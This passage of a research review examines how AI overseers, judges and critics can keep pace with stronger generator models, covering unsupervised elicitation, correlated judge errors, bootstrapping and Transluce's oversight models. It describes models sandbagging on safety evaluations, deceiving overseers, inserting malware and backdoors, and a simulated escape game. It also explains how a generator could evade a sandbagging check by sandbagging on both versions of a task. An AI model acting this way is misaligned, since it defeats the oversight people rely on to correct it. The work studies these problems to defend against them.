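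| Task | Trained on labels supplied from outside | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% (labels from people) | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

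People got only about 60% of the blog pairs right, so the method brought out a skill that human labels could not have conveyed well. The models' own labels also worked better than labels with the same number of random mistakes, which suggests that these labels followed a concept the models already had. But on the three tasks that had correct labels, the models' own labels did slightly worse than the correct ones, as one would expect if the method only surfaces skill.

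The researchers also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming.

Both the concept and the base model limit what ICM can do. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing directed the model to that criterion. On the questions about misconceptions, ICM matched correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model but fell somewhat short with an eight-billion-parameter one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, proving that such methods succeed when the pre-trained model already approximates the process that produced the data well.

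### When the model brings out the wrong concept

An overseer would have to work on messier material than these benchmarks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested three difficulties it would probably face. In place of ICM, they included a related method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. They also tested methods that train on easy labelled examples and apply the result to hard ones.

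The first difficulty arises when another feature stands out more than truth. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

Flaws may also be rare. The researchers tested how well methods could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when the available training sets were 99% or 100% safe. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 50% for guessing. No method that learned from these unbalanced sets exceeded 75%. A method that learned from easy, labelled comparisons of numbers instead reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only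 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Some questions have no answer the model could know. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, the methods were about as confident on the political statements as on the mathematics. Combining several predictors or adding easy labelled examples helped only in some cases.

These failures are especially dangerous in an overseer because people may not notice them. People would use unsupervised elicitation where they have no correct labels, so they could not check whether it had elicited truth or something that merely correlates with truth.

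### Shared blind spots

An overseer and a generator with the same base model probably share many mistakes. Even models from different companies often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after accounting for shared developers.

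This affects judges that rely on their own answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, and a stronger model answers those and another 10% correctly. The judge rejects the stronger model's answers to that additional 10% because its own answers are wrong. Both are wrong on the remaining 10%, and the judge accepts the stronger model's answer when they make the same mistake, say 60% of the time. It therefore rates the stronger model at 86% instead of 90%. A weaker model that is right on 60% of questions, all of which the judge also gets right, would be rated at 72% if it shared the judge's mistakes at the same rate. Kim and colleagues found that real judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones.

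Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%).

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they carry about as much evidence as

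n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4.

Some of the apparent overlap in strong judges' errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently chose the worse answer 4% of the time, the judges would score about 92%, as these three did, and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds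 of judge shared errors, but could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.

Training does not seem to remove the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues trained three open models as judges with GRPO, the average correlation fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Mixing models of different strength helped more. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five weaker judges raised this to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone.

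Developers therefore face a trade-off in choosing the overseer's base model. Using the generator's own base model gives the overseer the most ability to draw on, but the overseer is likely to miss the same flaws as the generator. A different base model may help it catch some of those flaws but leave it weaker overall.

### The generator's unused skill

Surfacing skill takes little change to a model, and that applies to the generator as well. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K's school word problems while changing only 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, far too few to store the arithmetic the problems require. On harder mathematics, they kept 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

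An overseer's lead is therefore fragile if it comes from having had more training than the generator. Anyone who can fine-tune the generator could close the gap with a short training run. Even without further training, a user could bring out some of the same skill by sampling the generator many times. To judge whether an overseer is strong enough, a developer should compare it with what the generator could do after such training, as well as what it can do now.

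### What a forecaster should expect

If training only surfaces skill, oversight should improve with each new base model and flatten in between. The best evidence for this pattern comes from models that solve problems, not from critics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate R after an amount C of computing to the curve

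R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the amount of compute needed for half the possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R0 is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The model reaches 40% at Cmid and about 56% with ten times as much compute, but another tenfold increase adds only about 3 points. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, early results were a good predictor of the rest. A larger model had a higher ceiling.

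The ceiling also depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% with the same base model. This fits the elicitation view if the weaker method had left some of the base model's skill unused, but oversight could still jump noticeably without a new base model.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to play chess to study the base model's role. Models that were better at predicting human moves after pre-training tended to solve more puzzles after reinforcement learning. In the larger models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16, while more pre-training raised pass@16. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before. A forecast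 based only on a few attempts by the base model would miss such gains.

A new base model also improves the generator. Overseers should get steadily better at a fixed task, such as checking path handling in ordinary programs, but they may not improve relative to the newest generator. They could even get worse relative to it for a while if developers release a new generator before training an overseer on the same base model.

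A forecaster could estimate the next plateau from a new base critic's pass@k on known flaws, before anyone trains it.

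## If training creates skill: whether an overseer can pull ahead

If training can add abilities the base model lacked, the base critic's pass@k would no longer cap how good the overseer can become. But developers can train the generator too, so the overseer may improve every year and still catch a smaller share of the generator's flaws.

### The growth-rate condition

Let S be the overseer's skill at checking and D the difficulty of checking the generator's newest work, measured on the same scale. When both models go through a round of training, the overseer's lead, S − D, grows only if

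gain in S > gain in D

On the Elo scale, the lead translates into a chance that the overseer succeeds:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S) / 400))

As an invented example, suppose S and D both start at 1,000 and each round of training adds 150 points to S. The table compares a generator whose work becomes 100 points harder to check each round with one whose work becomes 200 points harder.

| Round | S | Success on the round-0 generator's work | Success on the newest work, if D rises by 100 | Success on the newest work, if D rises by 200 |
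|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1,150 | 70% | 57% | 43% |
| 2 | 1,300 | 85% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 1,450 | 93% | 70% | 30% |

The overseer learns equally fast in both cases. Testing it only on old work would show its success rate rising to 93%, even if its success rate on current work had fallen to 30%. A developer can measure the two gains separately. Running one overseer on the work of successive generators shows how D changes, and running successive overseers on the work of one generator shows how S changes.

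D does not have to rise as fast as the generator's general ability. Engels estimated both sides of the condition by fitting lines to the results of oversight games. Let a be the number of points of checking skill that an overseer gains for each point of general ability, and b the number of points by which a generator becomes harder to oversee for each point of its own. The condition becomes

a × overseer's gain in general ability > b × generator's gain in general ability

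If a is twice b, an overseer can keep pace while its general ability grows half as fast. In debate and in Wargames, a simulated escape from an AI company, a was positive and b was close to zero. In the game about backdoors in code, b was larger than a. Stronger models did better there because more of their backdoors worked, although the working ones were no more likely to escape notice. The lines flatten at both ends because a model needs some minimum ability to play a game at all and eventually has nothing left to learn about it.

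Oversight can still be poor when the slope is favourable. Engels estimated that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time at a 400-point gap, which is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random.

### Christiano's bootstrapping

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind AI safety via debate, also proposed a way to keep the overseer ahead. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a version in which a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on, until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limits progress.

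In the example, a person named Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. Hugh rates some of the actions Arthur proposes, and these ratings are used to train a model that predicts how Hugh would rate the rest. While rating an action, Hugh can ask another copy of Arthur for help. To rate a program that opens files, for instance, Hugh might have one copy list every place the program compares paths and another try each comparison on the names of neighbouring directories. As Arthur learns, Hugh and Arthur together become a more capable overseer, so Arthur later trains on better ratings.

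Time and help give the overseer an advantage over a generator of equal ability. Developers satisfy the growth-rate condition by limiting the gain in D so that each new generator stays within that advantage. This works only if they are willing to wait for the overseer, and a competitor who trains a generator on programming tests doesn't need to wait.

Engels studied such chains, in which each model that passes oversight becomes the overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the steps' probabilities of success multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the final generator is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that a and b are both 1. Also suppose that an overseer has a 600-point advantage over a generator of equal general ability.

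| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% |

Shorter steps help at first, but with eight steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit. Without the 600-point advantage, a single step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Chaining therefore cannot make up for the lack of an advantage over equals, and the proposal depends on time and help giving the overseer a large advantage.

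The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. If Hugh misses a kind of flaw, Arthur learns to treat it as acceptable, and the copies that help Hugh in the next round will probably miss it too.

The advantage could also shrink. Time and help might let the overseer check work 100 points above its own level in the first round, 50 in the second and 25 in the third. If the advantage keeps halving, the chain will never rise more than 200 points above its start. If the advantage stays at 100, there is no such limit. The gap that Song and colleagues measured soon shrank to almost nothing, although their loops had nobody in Hugh's role.

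### Oversight as a separate skill

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argued in early 2026 that overseers could pull ahead by specialising. In his view, general-purpose assistants will not be superhuman at oversight until AI is superhuman in general, which is too late. AI has improved fastest where training data is plentiful, so Steinhardt proposes generating large amounts of data for oversight. This would raise S without requiring a more capable base model.

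The argument relies on many oversight findings being hard to make but easy to confirm. It may take a long search to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but anyone can then run the assistant in that situation and inspect the code. Training can reward each confirmed finding, much as RLVR rewards correct answers. Transluce trained models this way to search for prompts that bring out harmful behaviour, and found cases in which models encouraged self-harm or reinforced a user's delusions.

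Data is also abundant, because every model produces it. One collection of records of AI agents at work can contain 400 million tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has about 2.3 million neurons to study. Schwettmann (2025), also at Transluce, similarly argues in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that specialised overseers trained on large amounts of safety data could keep pace with advancing models.

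### The neuron explainer

Steinhardt's main evidence comes from describing neurons, the units inside a language model that each produce a number, called an activation, for every token. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained an "explainer" model to read the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and describe in words what makes it respond. A second model uses only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

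For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description that listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and fine-tuned it on the best ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and they used the best of these for 8,000 neurons to train an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B. This smaller explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that wrote its training data. Steinhardt says it beat GPT-4, which is probably about ten times its size.

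People did slightly worse than the automated method. The best of 25 descriptions from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.61 on average, and descriptions by people scored 0.55.

This is good evidence that a small specialist can beat a larger general model at a narrow oversight task. It is weaker evidence that training creates skill, because GPT-4o-mini had already written the good descriptions among its 50 attempts. Training mostly made good descriptions more frequent, which still raises S, but only up to the level of the best attempts.

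The explainer was also about as large as the model it described, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the experiment did not test oversight of a stronger model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that an earlier version of the method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. If so, D rises with the size of the model under study. The descriptions also cover only a neuron's strongest responses, but Choi and colleagues found that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker ones.

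### Objections and replies

One reader who welcomed Steinhardt's proposal asked how to train overseers on tasks where findings are hard to confirm, such as detecting reward hacks that fool expert programmers or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) on safety research. Steinhardt replied that such properties can hopefully be broken down into simpler ones that people can check, so an overseer that understands the simpler properties and how they combine could recognise the original one. The experiments on combining skills give this some support, but they also show that a model can master every individual skill and still fail to combine them.

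The same reader worried that a generator, as it becomes more capable, could learn to deceive even an overseer that grades outputs better than any person. Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch this, but he also doubts that training models against an overseer's verdicts is the right long-term approach to alignment. Using the overseer only for audits would give the generator fewer chances to learn the overseer's weaknesses. The reader pointed out that this would also make the overseer less useful, since developers could not train on what it finds.

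Another reader asked whether the explainer had only learned to write descriptions that the scoring model favors. Steinhardt answered that the score compares predictions with real activations, so an explainer cannot raise it just by sounding persuasive. The explainer could still learn to write descriptions that suit the particular model making the predictions, and Steinhardt thinks this probably happens to some extent. But in manual spot checks, the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

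The proposal has since become more ambitious. In the September talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2026) describes assistants that could answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes building such assistants by turning each question into a program.

To look for sandbagging, for example, a program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and has the model do each one twice, once with a label saying it is a safety evaluation. Another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the label lowered the average by more than 1.5 points. The assistant trains on the results of many such programs. It might be told that the drop exceeded 1.5 points and have to predict which kind of task the program used. Transluce wants about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each,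 which would give a billion training examples.

The record of what a program returned is always correct, so in that sense the training data cannot be wrong. But when a language model supplies the ratings, the record shows only how that model rated the answers. A generator that recognised both versions of a task as a test, and sandbagged on both, would show no drop in performance between them. Transluce has so far published predictions for this plan but no results.

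### Critics that fall behind

A critic can fall behind even when the generator is not trying to fool it. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks with many steps. The agent made an attempt, a critic explained what went wrong, and the agent tried again. Both models started from Qwen3-4B, and the critic earned a reward when the second attempt scored higher than the first.

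| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping on a simulated website | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household chores in a text game | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Simulated science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Searching for answers to questions | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered the score by about 8 points on average, and on two of the tasks the agent did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. Li and colleagues also found that the agent's typical mistakes changed during training, so advice that suited an early version could be useless or misleading later.

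They adjusted the critic's reward for this. If s is the score of the first attempt and r the score of the second, both between 0 and 1, the critic earns

log((1.1 − s) / (1.1 − r))

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 is rewarded about 5.6 times as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.15, so training encourages the critic to look for the small mistakes that remain once the agent is good.

The frozen critic had missed all of this training, so it may have done worse partly because it never learned the tasks. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) separates the two explanations better. Its evaluator, which has eight billion parameters, reads several answers from the current generator and writes yes-or-no criteria that distinguish them. After one round of training for both models, the researchers trained the evaluator further on answers from either the original generator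 or the new one. Training on the new answers brought larger gains, and continuing with the old ones sometimes made the evaluator worse. The updated evaluator also supervised the next round better than the previous evaluator did.

The study also shows that a supervisor's score on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it trains a generator. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 85.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.8% for the trained evaluator. But a generator trained with the larger model's scores won 35.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, down from 38.5% before training. Trained with the smaller evaluator, it won 67.1%. A language model judged these comparisons, so its biases may have influenced the result.

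An evaluator can keep up with the generator without learning which answers are better. Part of its reward for each criterion is v(1 − v), where v is the share of answers that meet the criterion, so this part is highest when half of them do. "The answer contains an error" and "the answer contains no error" would earn the same v(1 − v), although they favour opposite answers. The evaluator therefore also earns a reward for agreeing with existing rankings of other answers. Removing this second reward lowered average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, probably because the base model already tended to write criteria that good answers meet. On work too advanced for the base model to judge, the rankings would matter more and be harder to obtain.

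*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that the generator's ability to use advice changes too. A comment that was too difficult for an early version to act on may help a later one, so a critic has to learn both where its generator fails and what advice it can use.

### Weak critics of stronger models

An overseer might not need to be ahead if its comments help a stronger model find its own mistakes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026) tested this by having a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it.

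| Test | Strong model and critic | One attempt, without → with critic | Within 16 attempts, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

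The critic in the last row solved only 40.0% of the AIME problems itself, yet the strong model did better with the critic's comments. The gain is small, though: 3.3 points on 60 problems is two more solved. The gain within 16 attempts on GPQA means little, because 16 random guesses among a question's four options would include the right answer 99% of the time.

The gain on IFEval is larger, but the critic may account for only part of it. The comparison doesn't test the strong model revising without a critique or critiquing itself. In one variant, the researchers deliberately reused a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, when they could find such a critique. The strong model still scored 88.0% within 16 attempts, much closer to the 90.8% with ordinary critiques than to the 77.8% with none. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from having a second try at the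 answer.

The researchers then used critiques from weaker models to train stronger ones. For each question, the strong model wrote eight answers, the weak model criticised them, and the strong model revised them. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a relevance check. They then trained the strong model by self-distillation, as in self-trained verification, but with the weak model's critique in place of the reference solution.

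On IFEval, Phi-4's average score rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. On 121 science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%, so the peak overstates the lasting gain.

The method also needed correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, so it does not show that a weak critic can supervise work nobody knows how to grade. The training improved the generator but left the critic the same, which means D could rise while S did not change in the growth-rate condition. A weak critic may help train a stronger model and then have more trouble finding that model's remaining flaws.

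### Which tasks have a source of truth

If training can create skill, the outlook for each oversight task depends largely on whether something outside the overseer can confirm its findings.

| Oversight task | What can confirm a finding | What a forecaster should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a model's internal activity | Measurements of that activity | Steady gains from more data and computation, though perhaps slower on larger models |
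| Finding prompts that cause a known kind of harmful behaviour | Running the prompt and inspecting the output | Small specialists that beat larger general models |
| Finding flaws in programs and mathematics | Tests, known answers and proof checkers | Fast gains for overseers and generators alike |
| Detecting backdoors or sandbagging that researchers planted | A record of what they planted | High scores on planted cases, with uncertain transfer to natural ones |
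| Predicting whether a research idea will work | A later experiment | Gains that depend on how cheap and quick experiments are |
| Judging research plans, policy arguments and reward hacks that fool experts | Only the opinions of people or other models | Progress up to the level of the judges, then rising scores that may mean nothing |

Overseers have the best chance of pulling ahead at describing internal activity and finding harmful prompts, because ordinary training does not reward a generator for making either task harder. That would change if developers trained the generator against the overseer's findings. Even a very good search for harmful prompts can miss some, so finding none does not prove that a model is safe.

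In programming and mathematics, the tests that train a critic also train the generator. A critic may become excellent at spotting faulty path checks just as generators stop writing them, and the remaining flaws will be the ones both models find hard. The critic's lead could grow if developers spend more on training it than on training the generator, or if checking gets easier, for example because generators write computer-verifiable proofs.

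For the tasks in the last row, progress depends on skills carrying over from tasks with a source of truth. Transluce plans an early test of this using models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It predicts that training on about 100 oversight tasks at once will improve performance on individual tasks more than training on each one alone. At a larger scale, it expects the assistant to beat several baselines without task-specific training. If neither happens, a forecaster should expect overseers to improve one task at a time, and only where someone can build a reliable check.
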